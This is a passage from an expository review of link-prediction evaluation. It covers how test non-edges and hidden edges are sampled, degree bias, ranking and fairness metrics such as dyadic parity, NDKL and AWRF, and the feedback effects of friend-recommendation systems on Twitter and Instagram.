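Li and colleagues found that in three large benchmark networks almost none of the random non-edges had a shared neighbour, which made them trivial to reject. In a dense network such as the drug interaction network ogbl-ddi, however, most random pairs do share neighbours. They also objected that users of link prediction usually want links for a particular node, while the standard test compares every real edge with the same set of unrelated pairs.

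For each hidden edge between u and v, their replacement, HeaRT, uses only non-edges that contain u or v. There are too many to score them all, so it keeps a fixed number that several simple scores rank as most plausible. Results from repeated training runs varied less under HeaRT on all the datasets, so the standard test itself caused some of the instability in its results.

If the common neighbours score helps to choose the non-edges, they are by construction the hardest for that score to distinguish from real edges, so comparing it with a neural network is no longer neutral. Hard non-edges may also differ in degree from real edges. The web page *degree bias in link prediction* argues that correcting for degree also reduces the difference in distance, but that correcting for distance may leave degree available as a shortcut.

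The number of non-edges in the test matters as much as their type. Suppose a node has 10,000 possible partners and a predictor ranks the right one 500th, for a reciprocal rank of 0.002. If the test draws only 1,000 wrong partners at random, about 50 of them will rank above the right one, and the reciprocal rank will be about 0.02. If the test draws a single wrong partner, the right one will rank above it 95% of the time.

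Research on networks with dated edges has moved towards easier tests. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) recounts that an early study of Wikipedia edits, Reddit posts and music listening ranked the next item against every item in the dataset. Later work used the same data for a yes-or-no task with sampled non-edges, in which EdgeBank, a baseline that only remembers past edges, performs strongly. A later benchmark compared results using 1,000 random candidates, 1,000 better-chosen ones and all candidates, and found that they depended on the set.

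### Giving every node the same weight

Menand and Seshadhri argued in 2024 that neither AUROC nor the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision, describes performance well in sparse networks. They proposed scoring each node separately. For a node with d hidden edges, the predictor lists its k most likely partners. If h of them are right, the measure takes the larger of precision (h/k) and recall (h/d):

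score of a node = h / min(k, d)

The final result is the average over nodes. The combined measure removes the ceiling on recall for nodes with many hidden edges and a similar ceiling on precision for nodes with few, so a perfect predictor scores 1 for every node that has a hidden edge.

Chance still favours well-connected nodes, as it does with precision, but only those with more than k hidden edges.

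Because each node counts once in the score, a predictor can't get a high score by doing well only on hubs, which have many of the edges but are a small share of the nodes. But the score doesn't show which types of partner are on each node's list. A predictor could recommend the same popular nodes to every node and still score well on those whose lists included some correct guesses.

*Hyperbolic Graph Embedders for Link Prediction and Topology Reconstruction* (2026) reports such a measure alongside others. It ranks all unconnected pairs and gives precision at a cut-off equal to the number of hidden edges, precision at smaller cut-offs, and the per-node measure for lists of ten. It also converts precision into decibels relative to random guessing, so 20 decibels means 100 times the precision of chance.

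### Which real edges to hide

The repairs so far change the non-edges, but the choice of hidden edges matters too. *Missing links prediction* (2026) points out that hiding edges uniformly at random favours well-connected nodes, so it also tests two alternatives. One hides an edge with probability inversely proportional to the product of its endpoints' degrees, and the other picks a node at random and then one of its edges.

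Bi, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction*, measured how much this matters with eight methods on 45 small networks, the largest with 1,882 nodes. They kept 80% of the edges visible and hid the rest. The probability of keeping an edge was proportional to the degree product raised to a power β:

probability of keeping an edge ∝ (k(x) · k(y))^β

With β = 0, every edge is equally likely to be sampled into the visible set. With β = −1, an edge between two nodes of degree 2 is 100 times as likely to be sampled as an edge between two nodes of degree 20, so the hidden edges are mostly between well-connected nodes.

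AUROC changed markedly with β for all eight methods and usually peaked between −1 and −0.5, when the hidden edges joined well-connected nodes. Below that range, too few hub edges remained visible for the methods to learn from. Accuracy was lower when the hidden edges joined poorly connected nodes, because there was less evidence about those nodes.

Bi, Deng and colleagues also cite a finding that edges truly missing from networks lie more often between low-degree nodes. If this holds generally, a test that hides edges at random is easier than the real task. It also obscures hub bias, because it contains relatively few of the edges that a predictor favouring hubs would miss.

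Methods with parameters need a second sample, called a validation set, to tune their settings. In these experiments, neither a random validation set nor one resembling the hidden edges was the best choice.

### What audits in 2026 found

*Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* tested the degree product against five kinds of non-edge on the same network of 383 dark-web sites. Two groups of directories supply 94.8% of the links between sites. 75.5% of sites link to no other site, so a random non-edge usually starts from one of these.

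| How the test chooses non-edges | AUROC of the degree product |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.976 to 0.978 |
| Harder pairs, chosen by network structure | 0.985 |
| Harder pairs, chosen by content | 0.989 |
| In proportion to degree | 0.665 |
| Same source, with a target of similar degree | 0.550 |

The degree product scored slightly higher on the harder pairs, which supports the warning that methods can still use degree as a shortcut when the non-edges are hard. Correcting for degree lowered the score by about 0.3, and matching each real edge individually lowered it further.

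The ranking of the methods changed too. With random non-edges, the degree product scored slightly higher than a logistic regression that used both network structure and page content (0.967). With individual matching, the regression scored 0.672 and a graph autoencoder scored 0.899. The autoencoder had therefore learned something other than degree, which the standard test could not show. The network is small and comes from one crawl, so the exact figures may not hold for other networks.

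In *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) rechecked a method that improves overlap scores with a measure of each node's importance. For pairs with a shared neighbour, it multiplies the overlap score by 1 + ω·C(x)·C(y), where C(x) is the importance of node x and ω is a weight. For pairs without one, it replaces the overlap score of zero with a small multiple of C(x)·C(y).

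The published version used PageRank, the share of time a random walker spends at a node, as the measure of importance. Zhang and Zhao tested this version on eight networks, comparing the hidden edges with every non-edge. The reported improvement did not hold up for six of the seven overlap scores. One reason is that PageRank values are tiny. In a network of 1,000 nodes the average is 0.001, so with ω = 5 the multiplier is about 1.000005 and barely changes the scores. PageRank also adds little information beyond degree, since the rank correlation between the two was above 0.89.

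They then tried DomiRank, a measure of node importance based on a model of competition between neighbours, which depends less on degree. Combined with resource allocation, it reached an average AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.774 for the degree product. But with degree-matched non-edges, the degree product fell to 0.508 and the combined scores did slightly worse than the plain overlap scores. The earlier gains in AUROC had also not produced more correct predictions at the top of the ranking.

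Replacing the zeros probably explains part of this pattern. Pairs with no shared neighbour would otherwise tie at the bottom of the list. Ordering them by the importance of their endpoints helps separate real edges from random non-edges, whose endpoints tend to be less important. This raises AUROC but changes little at the top of the list.

### A shortcut in the training batches

Another shortcut comes from how training groups examples into batches. Maguire and Dasmahapatra (2026), in *Mini-Batch Class Composition Bias in Link Prediction*, gave trained models a batch containing only real edges. Most of the models classified about half of those edges as non-edges, even though the models had good Hits@k scores.

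Their explanation involves batch normalisation, a common step that subtracts the batch average from each value inside a network and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Training batches contain edges and non-edges in equal numbers. Suppose that the network has learned to output 1 for an edge and 0 for a non-edge. In a batch with K⁺ edges and K⁻ non-edges, normalisation turns these values into

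edge: +√(K⁻/K⁺)  non-edge: −√(K⁺/K⁻)

In a balanced batch the values are always +1 and −1, so the model can always classify the higher half as edges. When a batch contains only real edges, the model still rejects the lower half.

Maguire and Dasmahapatra removed the regularity by giving each batch a random share of edges. With 90% edges, the values become +0.33 and −3, and with 10% they become +3 and −0.33. A rule tuned to balanced batches therefore no longer works reliably. The table shows some of the changes in Hits@100.

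| Model and network | Balanced batches | Random share of edges |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, ogbl-collab | 42.0% | 16.4% |
| BUDDY, Amazon computers | 56.1% | 42.5% |
| BUDDY, ogbl-ppa | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| GCN, Cora | 83.9% | 83.5% |
| NCN, computer science co-authors | 76.0% | 82.3% |

Accuracy fell in most cases, sometimes sharply, while the models' internal representations separated the classes of nodes, such as research topics, much more clearly. Maguire and Dasmahapatra conclude that high scores may overstate how much the models learn about the network. The largest drops may instead have occurred because unbalanced batches make training harder.

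If a pair's score depends on the other pairs in its batch, systematic bias is also harder to measure. A fraction@k curve needs scores that are comparable across all candidates, but the ranking could change with how the researcher batched them.

### Which measure to trust

Bi, Jiao and colleagues tested how often measures disagree. They ranked 25 methods by each measure on each of 340 networks, then correlated the rankings. Agreement was close, with an average correlation of 0.94, among three measures that emphasise the top of the list: the area under the precision-recall curve, the area under the curve of precision@k, and NDCG. AUROC agreed with these only moderately. A version of AUROC that puts very heavy weight on the first few predictions agreed least with the other measures.

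They recommend reporting AUROC together with one of the three similar measures. Precision at a single cut-off k adds little to those three measures when k is small, and is not very informative about the method when k is large. It makes sense where the application fixes the cut-off. For example, a shop that shows each customer eight products can use precision@8.

The argument for including AUROC in that advice is that it contains information the other measures lack. A weak correlation with those measures can't show that the information is useful, since a measure unrelated to any practical goal would also correlate weakly with them. The rarity example suggests that much of what AUROC adds concerns the order of pairs too far down the list for anyone to look at. AUROC can matter when a researcher wants to know how well a model describes a whole network, but it is a poor guide to the quality of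 a short list.

Disagreement between measures also lets researchers report selectively, and Bi, Jiao and colleagues worry that they may include only the measures on which their method wins. With the usual random non-edges, reporting several measures doesn't solve the degree problem. According to the web page *degree bias in link prediction*, Hits@k and MRR gave qualitatively similar results to AUROC, with degree-based methods doing well wherever degrees were very unequal.

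### When degree is real information

The main objection to matching on degree is that well-connected nodes do gain more edges, so matching removes some useful information from the test. The hub network is the extreme case, because its edges form at random given the degrees. Two hubs are 25 times as likely to have an edge as an average pair, and the degree product is the best possible predictor. It scores 0.80 with random non-edges but only 0.5, the same as guessing, with degree-matched ones.

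According to the web page, the correction removes only the advantage created by sampling, and degree-based methods will still do well in networks where degree drives edge formation, such as a drug network. This can't be right in general, as the hub network shows. It also fails for a network whose hubs tend to connect to each other. Suppose that 40% of the edges join two hubs, 20% join a hub to an ordinary node and 40% join two ordinary nodes, with the same degrees as before. The degree-matched non-edges are split 25%, 50% and 25%. The degree product again scores exactly 0.5, because its high scores for edges between hubs are offset by its low scores for edges between ordinary nodes.

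The reply can hold in some cases, such as dense networks. The sampler has to skip pairs that already have an edge, and in a dense network these are mostly pairs of hubs. The nodes in the remaining non-edges therefore have lower degrees than those in the real edges, so degree still partly distinguishes the two groups.

Medical researchers face the same trade-off when they match patients with healthy people of the same age. Matching makes the comparison fairer for studying diet, but it prevents the study from measuring the effect of age. Degree-matched tests can show whether a model has learned anything beyond degree, which is usually what a developer comparing architectures wants to know. Someone who needs to know how many of the first 500 predictions will be right should test on all candidate pairs in their natural proportions, as Sinha and colleagues did on a large sample, and include a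 degree-only baseline for comparison.

A per-user test cancels part of the degree signal, even when the researcher doesn't intend it to. *Your Temporal Link Predictor Is Blind to Who Is Active* (2026) makes this point about networks with dated edges, where the usual random non-edge has the same source node and time as the real edge and differs only in its target. The source's activity at that time adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect the comparison. It can affect the result only when the non-edges have other source nodes, as in tests that draw them from pairs connected in the past. A model with no information about who is active can therefore do well at choosing a partner for a given node but badly at picking the most likely pairs in the whole network.

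## Fairness measures and what they miss

Systematic bias raises a question of fairness when its edge types correlate with a sensitive attribute, such as gender, age or nationality, and the edges are valuable. A predictor that lists too many interactions with hub proteins wastes laboratory time. The same bias can be unfair on a professional network, because the platform uses predictions to suggest contacts, and people benefit from the contacts they make.

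Jobs are the usual example. Mattos and colleagues cite research in which closed circles of men pass on more job leads and higher-status contacts than the networks of women and minorities do. By one estimate, white women receive 33% fewer leads. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Dyadic Fairness*, give the example of a news app that learns a user's politics and shows only stories the user already agrees with. A critique of that paper, also titled *On Dyadic Fairness* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), describes a hypothetical site that shows a job advert to everyone it predicts is connected to someone who responded to it. If a man responds and the site predicts mostly links between men, few women see the advert, although nobody chose the audience by gender. Public services can have the same problem. Oldenburg and colleagues point to tools that help allocate scarce support for homeless people, where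 a low rank can mean fewer referrals.

### Favouring a group without knowing its members

A predictor can favour one group without knowing anyone's gender or nationality, because in a network with homophily the edges carry much of that information. Li and colleagues show how a graph neural network picks up this information. In one of their examples, two groups have four nodes each, and six of the nine edges connect nodes in the same group. Each node has one feature, which might describe a person's taste in music, and it averages 10 in one group and −10 in the other.

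Averaging each node's value once with its neighbours' values moves the group averages to 6.15 and −6.15, which shrinks the gap between them from 20 to 12.3. All the values in one group are still positive and all those in the other are negative, so a dot product gives every same-group pair a positive score and every cross-group pair a negative one. The model therefore ranks all same-group pairs first, even though it was never given the attribute.

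Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data is therefore not enough, and researchers have to measure the predictions themselves.

### Equal treatment of same-group and cross-group pairs

Li and colleagues proposed the measure that most later work uses. It sorts pairs into those with the same sensitive attribute (same-group pairs) and those with different ones (cross-group pairs). A predictor satisfies dyadic demographic parity if its scores have the same distribution for both. "Dyadic" means that the measure applies to pairs rather than individuals. In practice, researchers usually compare averages:

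ΔDP = |mean score of same-group pairs − mean score of cross-group pairs|

The argument for parity is that platforms tend to recommend people of the same religion or ethnic group to each other, and that these recommendations lead to segregation over time. Predicting same-group and cross-group pairs at equal rates creates more contact between groups.

Li and colleagues proved that dot-product scores come close to parity when the two groups have nearly the same average vector. If the average vectors are at most δ apart and no vector is longer than Q, then ΔDP is at most Q·δ. Developers can therefore aim to bring the averages together in training, but the ranking can still be very skewed even when the averages are equal.

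Suppose two groups have 100 people each. In one group, half the people have the vector (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0). In the other, half have (0, 1) and half have (0, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), as the theorem requires. Every cross-group pair scores 0, while same-group pairs score 1 or −1 in almost equal numbers and average −0.01. ΔDP is only 0.01, but the 4,900 highest-scoring pairs are all same-group pairs.

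### Two groups of pairs where there are three

Other researchers apply parity to the list of predictions instead of the scores. They compare the share of same-group candidates that the predictor selects with the share of cross-group candidates it selects. This version would detect the skew in the example above, but it has a different weakness.

Two social groups produce three types of pair, because a same-group pair can belong to either group. Mattos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that has 3 same-group and 11 cross-group candidates, from which a predictor selects ten. If x of the ten are same-group pairs, the gap is

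|x/3 − (10 − x)/11|

ΔDP is smallest at x = 2, where the predictor selects 67% of the same-group candidates and 73% of the cross-group ones, a difference of 0.06. The formula doesn't depend on which two same-group pairs the predictor selects, so a selection that favours pairs from one group and a more balanced selection can both have the best possible ΔDP.

The same numbers apply to the seven-node graph if we treat its two communities as social groups. Its three same-group candidates are A–C and B–C in the larger group and D–F in the smaller one. A predictor that selects A–C and B–C adds no new contact within the smaller group, but it gets the same ΔDP as one that selects A–C and D–F.

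A platform's recommender could suggest many more links between men than between women and still pass a fairness measure that only compares the total for same-gender links with the total for mixed ones. Mattos and colleagues warn that this imbalance can grow over repeated rounds of recommendations.

*FairDrop* (2021) describes two criteria from earlier work. The "mixed" criterion only separates same-group pairs from cross-group pairs, while the "subgroup" criterion divides pairs more finely. The paper also describes counting each edge twice, once for the group at each end, to check whether people take part in new links regardless of their group. The mixed criterion still became the common choice in research on fair link prediction.

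### Equal rates with unequal errors

Parity also doesn't measure whether the predictions are right. Suppose there are 1,000 same-group and 1,000 cross-group candidates, and 100 of each are real edges. A predictor selects all 100 real same-group edges and 100 cross-group pairs at random. It satisfies parity exactly, but all its same-group predictions are right and only about 10 of its 100 cross-group predictions are. According to the ICLR Blog Track critique, this can easily happen when the model has many more same-group edges to learn from.

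The critique sets parity beside two other families of criteria from research on fair classification:

- Independence, which includes demographic parity, requires the scores to be unrelated to the type of pair.
- Separation requires this among real edges and among non-edges, taken separately.
- Sufficiency requires that pairs with the same score are equally likely to be edges, whatever their type.

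Sufficiency is close to calibration within each edge type. The three criteria can't all hold except in special cases. Suppose that same-group pairs have a 20% chance of being edges and cross-group pairs a 5% chance. Scores of 0.20 and 0.05 satisfy sufficiency but leave a parity gap of 0.15. Giving every pair a score of 0.125 closes the gap but violates sufficiency, because same-group pairs are four times as likely to be edges as cross-group pairs with the same score.

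Parity and separation measures can give different impressions of the same model. Li and colleagues reported both for node2vec on a university friendship network, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The model's ΔDP, a parity measure, was 2.8 percentage points, but the share of real edges it missed differed between same-group and cross-group pairs by up to 12.6 points, depending on the score required to predict an edge. The second figure is the largest gap at any threshold, so it is bound to look worse than an average. Still, a reader who saw only ΔDP would think the model treated the two kinds of pair almost alike.

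### Unequal treatment inside one group

A predictor can also select same-group and cross-group pairs at equal rates while linking only hubs. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have 10 hubs, and no two people are connected yet. A predictor that selects every pair of hubs and no others predicts 90 of the 9,900 same-group pairs and 100 of the 10,000 cross-group pairs. The rates are 0.9% and 1%, so parity almost holds, but the other 180 people get no predicted links. If 18 of the 20 hubs are men, women fill only 10% of the places in the predicted pairs.

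Subramonian and colleagues raised this problem for GCNs, whose scores rise with the degrees of both nodes. They propose a measure that looks inside one social group, such as computer scientists, and splits it into two subgroups, such as men and women:

within-group gap = |mean score of pairs (man in the group, anyone in the group) − mean score of pairs (woman in the group, anyone in the group)|

In their example network of researchers in computer science and education, the men in computer science have three collaborators in their field on average and the women have 1.25. If every man and woman had exactly the average for their gender, the GCN formula would give men's pairs scores √(3/1.25), or about 1.5, times as high as women's. The gap in education may be different, so comparing all men with all women could miss the gap in computer science.

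Subramonian and colleagues tested the idea on three networks without giving the models the sensitive attributes. The table shows the gap in mean predicted probability, averaged over the groups.

| Network | Groups | Subgroups compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players on Twitter | Younger and older players | US and overseas | 1.3 points |
| Bank clients with similar accounts | Foreign workers and others | Men and women | 4.5 points |
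| Computer science papers | Programming languages and databases | Mainly US and mainly Chinese authors | 14.5 points |

Node degrees predicted these gaps moderately well. That supports the explanation, though the test doesn't measure how many recommendations each subgroup would receive.

Like ΔDP, the measure averages scores over pairs, so it can miss a skew among the top-ranked pairs. It also counts any difference between subgroups as unfair, so a predictor with accurate probabilities will show a gap if two subgroups form edges at different rates.

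### Measuring the mix at every rank

People pay most attention to the top of a list, so a fairness measure for rankings should give the top positions more weight. An unweighted average over the whole list doesn't, because it stays the same however the predicted node pairs are ordered.

Mattos and colleagues describe three top-ten rankings for a network in which 50% of edges join two members of group A, 30% join two members of group B and 20% join a member of A to a member of B. The first ranking has far too many A pairs. The other two match the network's proportions, but one puts the cross-group pairs last and the other spreads the pair types evenly through the list. All three could have the same ΔDP, because it compares mean scores, not the number or position of each type of pair in the list. The version of ΔDP that compares selection rates could detect the wrong proportions in the first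 ranking, but not the difference between the other two.

They recommend normalized discounted KL-divergence (NDKL), which comes from work on LinkedIn's search for job candidates. It has three steps.

1. After each rank k, find the mix of pair types among the first k predictions.
2. Measure how far this mix is from the target mix, using KL divergence. If the shares of the types are p₁, p₂, … and the target shares are t₁, t₂, …, the divergence is the sum of p·ln(p/t) over the types.
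3. Average these divergences over all ranks, giving rank k a weight of 1/log₂(k + 1).

Written as one formula,

NDKL = (1/Z) · Σₖ D(mix of the first k, target) / log₂(k + 1)

where Z is the sum of the weights. The first rank has a weight of 1, the second 0.63 and the tenth 0.29.

Suppose the target is 50% A pairs, 20% cross-group pairs and 30% B pairs, and the first ten predictions contain eight, zero and two of them. The divergence at rank ten is

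0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0 + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.376 − 0.081 = 0.295

The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. The missing cross-group pairs add nothing to the sum directly, and raise the divergence only because other pairs have taken their places.

Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), which Oldenburg and colleagues adapted to link prediction, calculates the mix of pair types only once. It adds up the weights of the ranks each pair type occupies, divides by the total weight to get that type's share of attention, and sums the absolute differences between these shares and their targets. The table compares the two measures on the three kinds of ranking that Mattos and colleagues describe, where X marks a cross-group pair.

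| First ten predictions | NDKL | AWRF |
|---|---|---|
| A A A A B A A A A B | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A A A A A B B B X X | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| A B X A B A A X B A | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Both measures score the evenly spread list best. NDKL gives the other two nearly the same score, because both start with a run of A pairs and NDKL counts the early ranks again in every longer prefix of the list. AWRF gives a much worse score to the list with no cross-group pairs.

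### The limits of NDKL

Even the well-mixed list has an NDKL of 0.20, because its first prediction can only be of one type and so cannot match a mix. No ranking can reach zero when there is more than one type, although Mattos and colleagues give zero as the lower limit. The unavoidable part of the score shrinks as the list grows. On a Facebook network, one method in their experiments had an NDKL of 0.29 for its top 100 predictions and 0.05 for its top 1,000. Values at different cut-offs are therefore not comparable.

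Values from different networks aren't comparable either, because the upper limit varies. It equals ln(1/s), where s is the smallest target share, so it is 1.6 in the example and 3.9 in a network of borrowers where only 2% of edges join two members of the smaller age group.

The borrower network also shows how NDKL can overlook a small group. If a ranking leaves out a type with target share t and keeps the others in proportion, the divergence is −ln(1 − t), or about 0.02 for a share of 2%. A predictor could exclude every link inside the smaller group and still have a lower NDKL than most methods that Mattos and colleagues tested on that network. Its AWRF would be about 0.04. Computing the divergence with the target mix first would make it infinite if any type were missing. Reporting the share of each type alongside the total is a simple remedy.

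Like parity, NDKL depends only on the types of pair, so it doesn't detect bias towards hubs. A list can have the target mix at every rank and still suggest the same few people in each group. A platform could also reach its target for cross-group suggestions across the whole network by showing them all to a handful of users, which leaves the mix wrong for individuals.

### What the reproduction confirmed

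Oldenburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of Mattos and colleagues on six networks and agreed with their main claims about the measures. When they grouped the results by how the predictions were split between the two types of same-group pair, ΔDP hardly changed from one split to the next, while NDKL varied substantially.

They also tested more than two groups, dividing borrowers into as many as ten age bands, which gives 55 types of pair. ΔDP stayed around 0.0001 however many bands there were, while NDKL and AWRF both rose, AWRF less steeply. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that NDKL rises partly because more types make it harder for a short list to match the target.

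Part of the contrast with ΔDP also follows from how the experiments define it. Their version compares the mean scores of same-group and cross-group pairs within the top of the ranking, where nearly all scores may be high. A list of 999 same-group pairs and one cross-group pair, all scored 0.99, would have a ΔDP of zero. The experiments confirm that this version can't detect a skewed mix of pairs, but a version that compares selection rates would respond to some of the same skews.

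The original numbers need more caution than the argument. Mattos and colleagues highlight a method called GraphAIR, which had a ΔDP of 0.00 and an NDKL of 0.67 on the borrower network. Oldenburg and colleagues did not rerun that method, but they found errors in the published code. The code calculated the target mix from the shares of people in each group instead of the shares of pairs, and it calculated parity from the attribute of only one person in each pair. For FairWalk, a version of node2vec that gives each group of neighbours an equal chance at every step, the original NDKL values ranged from 0.06 to 0.11, while the corrected values were 0.02 or 0.03 on every network.

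The corrected values may understate the bias that methods show in practice. Oldenburg and colleagues chose the non-edges for the test so that their mix of types matched that of the real edges, and even a random ranking of such a sample would come close to the target. The methods would probably land farther from the target on candidates in their natural proportions, which can have a very different mix.

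AWRF supported the same overall conclusion as NDKL, and the re-ranking method that Mattos and colleagues designed scored best on both. Some other methods ranked differently on the two measures. On a sample of the Slovak social network Pokec, DetConstSort, another re-ranking method, scored slightly better than FairWalk on NDKL (0.02 against 0.03) but twice as badly on AWRF (0.12 against 0.06). Oldenburg and colleagues recommend reporting both measures for attributes with many categories, and doing so would be sensible for two groups as well.

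### Which mix would be fair

Every measure in this section compares predictions with a target. Researchers disagree about what the target should be, and the choice of target can matter more than the choice of measure. The table shows the share of edges that join members of the same group in five networks that Li and colleagues used, and what that share would be among predicted edges if a method predicted same-group and cross-group pairs at equal rates.

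| Network | Attribute | Existing edges within a group | Predictions at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma students | Gender | 63% | 50% |
| North Carolina students | Gender | 55% | 51% |
| One user's Facebook circle | Gender | 57% | 54% |
| Cora | Topic of paper | 81% | 18% |
| Pubmed | Topic of paper | 75% | 36% |

A predictor that suggests edges within and between groups at equal rates reproduces only baseline homophily, the level expected from group sizes alone. For gender in the Facebook circle, this would be a small change. For topics in Cora, more than four fifths of the suggestions would have to link papers on different topics. Topic is only a stand-in for a sensitive attribute here, but existing friendships in a society with strong ethnic divisions could be similarly far from equal rates.

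The case for equal rates is strongest where separation itself causes harm, as when job leads never leave one group. The ICLR Blog Track critique argues that the case fails where people have good reasons to seek out their own group. Many marginalised people rely on safe spaces online, and suggesting hostile strangers to them can cause psychological harm and violate their privacy. Someone who feels isolated in daily life may be looking for the same-group contacts that parity would limit.

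Mattos and colleagues chose the mix of the existing network as their target. This avoids imposing an outside standard but takes the mix as given, whatever produced it. If discrimination has kept women down to 10% of the connections in a profession, a ranking that gives women 10% of new connections would meet this target exactly. Oldenburg and colleagues therefore call the target "a non-amplification objective, not a corrective one".

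Copying the existing mix can also hold back a change already under way. If a society is becoming less segregated, new friendships cross group lines more often than old ones.

A third group of methods aims for a more integrated mix of links than the existing network has. *Bursting the Filter Bubble* (Masrour, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) uses a criterion based on modularity, which measures how far the number of edges within groups exceeds the number expected by chance. *FairLP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changes the training network to balance its same-group and cross-group links. Such targets can counteract past discrimination, but how much integration is desirable, and for whom, is a value judgement that can't be determined from the data alone.

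Accuracy can't settle the choice either. The ICLR Blog Track critique objects to describing fairness as a trade-off with performance, since the edges in the test data may themselves reflect discrimination. If biased hiring kept two people from working together, the test data will have no link between them, and predicting one will count as an error.

All these targets also depend on which attribute the researcher picks, and on people having fixed, known categories. The critique notes that identities can change, that many people have good reason not to disclose theirs, and that some of the most marginalised people are missing from the data. Even when an attribute is recorded, it can be unclear which one a study used. Mattos and colleagues report that only 5% of the edges in one Pokec sample cross between groups, and they name gender as the attribute. Oldenburg and colleagues found that the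 paper and its code switched between gender and region. When they used gender, 54% of the edges crossed between groups, so the 5% figure probably describes regions. A ranking could match the existing mix of regions exactly and still suggest far too few friendships between men and women.

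## What happens when predictions become links

A fairness measure evaluates one ranking at one moment. On a social platform, users accept some of the suggestions, and each accepted suggestion becomes an edge in the network from which the platform computes the next ones. A bias in the predictions can therefore end up in the data. Gupta, Goel and colleagues describe Twitter's Who to Follow service in *WTF* and credit it with creating millions of connections a day. By some accounts, recommendations produce more than half of the links on social platforms.

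### One month at a time

The loop has four steps.

1. The platform scores the candidate pairs and shows each user the highest-ranked ones.
2. Users accept some suggestions and ignore the rest.
3. The accepted suggestions join the edges that people form on their own.
4. The platform retrains its model, or recomputes its scores, on the changed network.

Suppose people form 1,000 edges a month on their own, and half of these include a hub. The predictor suggests hub pairs at four times the odds of a hub edge in its latest training data. After training on a month in which 50% of edges include a hub (odds of 1 to 1), it suggests hub pairs 80% of the time (4 to 1). Users accept 250 suggestions, with no preference for either type, so 200 of these include a hub. Hub edges therefore make up (500 + 200)/1,250, or 56%, of the month's new edges.

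The next model trains on that month's edges. What happens after that depends on whether people's own choices change.

| Month | Hub share if people's own choices stay at 50% | Hub share if people's own choices copy last month's mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 61.5% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| 10 | 56.8% | 88.3% |

In the middle column, the loop soon settles, because 80% of the new edges come from choices that stay the same. In the last column, people tend to link to whoever has become more visible, so the share keeps rising.

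Accepted suggestions also make the bias look smaller once they are included in the edges used for comparison. If people's own choices stay at 50% hubs, the predictor's 84% hub suggestions in the second month are 34 points above those choices but only 27 points above all of that month's edges, which is less than the original 30.

The example assumes that users accept both types of suggestion equally often. If they accepted hub suggestions three times as often as others, 92% of the accepted suggestions in the first month would include a hub.

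### Twitter before and after follow suggestions

Twitter launched Who to Follow on 30 July 2010 and gave it to all users within about a week. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after the rollout. New follows rose about 22%, from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the feature probably caused most of the increase.

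The number of new followers per day rose for accounts of every size, by roughly 15% for those with fewer than 10,000 followers and by about 50% for those with 100,000 or more.

One might guess that the algorithm suggested popular accounts too often for their size. Su and colleagues showed that it didn't. They modelled a friend-of-friend suggestion as a random walk of two steps, from a user to someone they follow and on to someone that person follows. If the network is random apart from its follower counts, the chance that the walk ends at a given account is almost exactly

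followers of the account / all follow edges in the network

If an account with ten times the followers is suggested ten times as often, every account gets the same percentage boost. Twitter records from October 2015 roughly matched this pattern. Suggestions per follower varied by at most a factor of two and were lowest for the most popular accounts, probably because Twitter had deliberately reduced those accounts' weight.

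The gains were unequal partly because large accounts were already growing more slowly in percentage terms. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, and accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3%. If suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to both rates, the large accounts grow 50% faster and the small ones 17% faster, close to the measured gains. Users widened the gap by accepting suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion.

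The share of new follows that went to accounts with more than 10,000 followers rose from 25% to 29%. The 29% averages the extra follows with the much larger number that people were already making. If 25% of those other follows still went to such accounts, about 47% of the extra ones did. This estimate is rough, because small rounding errors in the two shares change it by several points.

The study shows only the short-term effect. Some of the extra follows might have happened later anyway. Su and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate the long-term effect accurately, because Twitter changed in many other ways. They add that without the feature, users might have turned to published lists of recommended accounts, which could have favoured celebrities even more. They also cite an earlier experiment that gave different recommenders to groups of about 600 people on IBM's internal social network.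 Friend-of-friend suggestions again helped popular users most.

### Women's visibility on Instagram

A preference for popular accounts can disadvantage a social group whose members are less popular on average. *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018) describes a study of 550,000 Instagram users by Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau. The researchers collected likes and comments in 2014, before Instagram suggested friends of friends, and calculated whom two common algorithms would have recommended.

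| Accounts | Women's share |
|---|---|
| All users in the sample | 54% |
| At least ten connections through likes and comments | 48% |
| Adamic-Adar would suggest them at least ten times | 36% |
| A two-step random walk would suggest them at least ten times | 30% |

At the very top, the shares were 26% with Adamic-Adar and 28% with the random walk. Some of these figures, which Martineau describes as an individual woman's chance of being suggested, are more likely women's shares of the suggested accounts. NYU Journalism's *How algorithms pick winners and losers* describes the top group that way, with 74% of recommendations going to men and 26% to women.

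Men were 1.2 times as likely to engage with other men's photos as with women's, while women were only 1.1 times as likely to engage with other women's photos as with men's. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) explains how this difference can disadvantage women even though they are the majority. Because men favour their own gender more strongly, popular men collect more connections, and an algorithm that follows connections reaches them more often.

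Stoica and colleagues also built a model of a growing network with a minority and a majority group. A newcomer either picks an existing account at random or copies someone else's connection, and copying favours popular accounts. The newcomer always accepts a connection within its own group but accepts one to the other group only with probability ρ. In the version with recommendations, some edges come from a two-step random walk, and the same acceptance rule applies.

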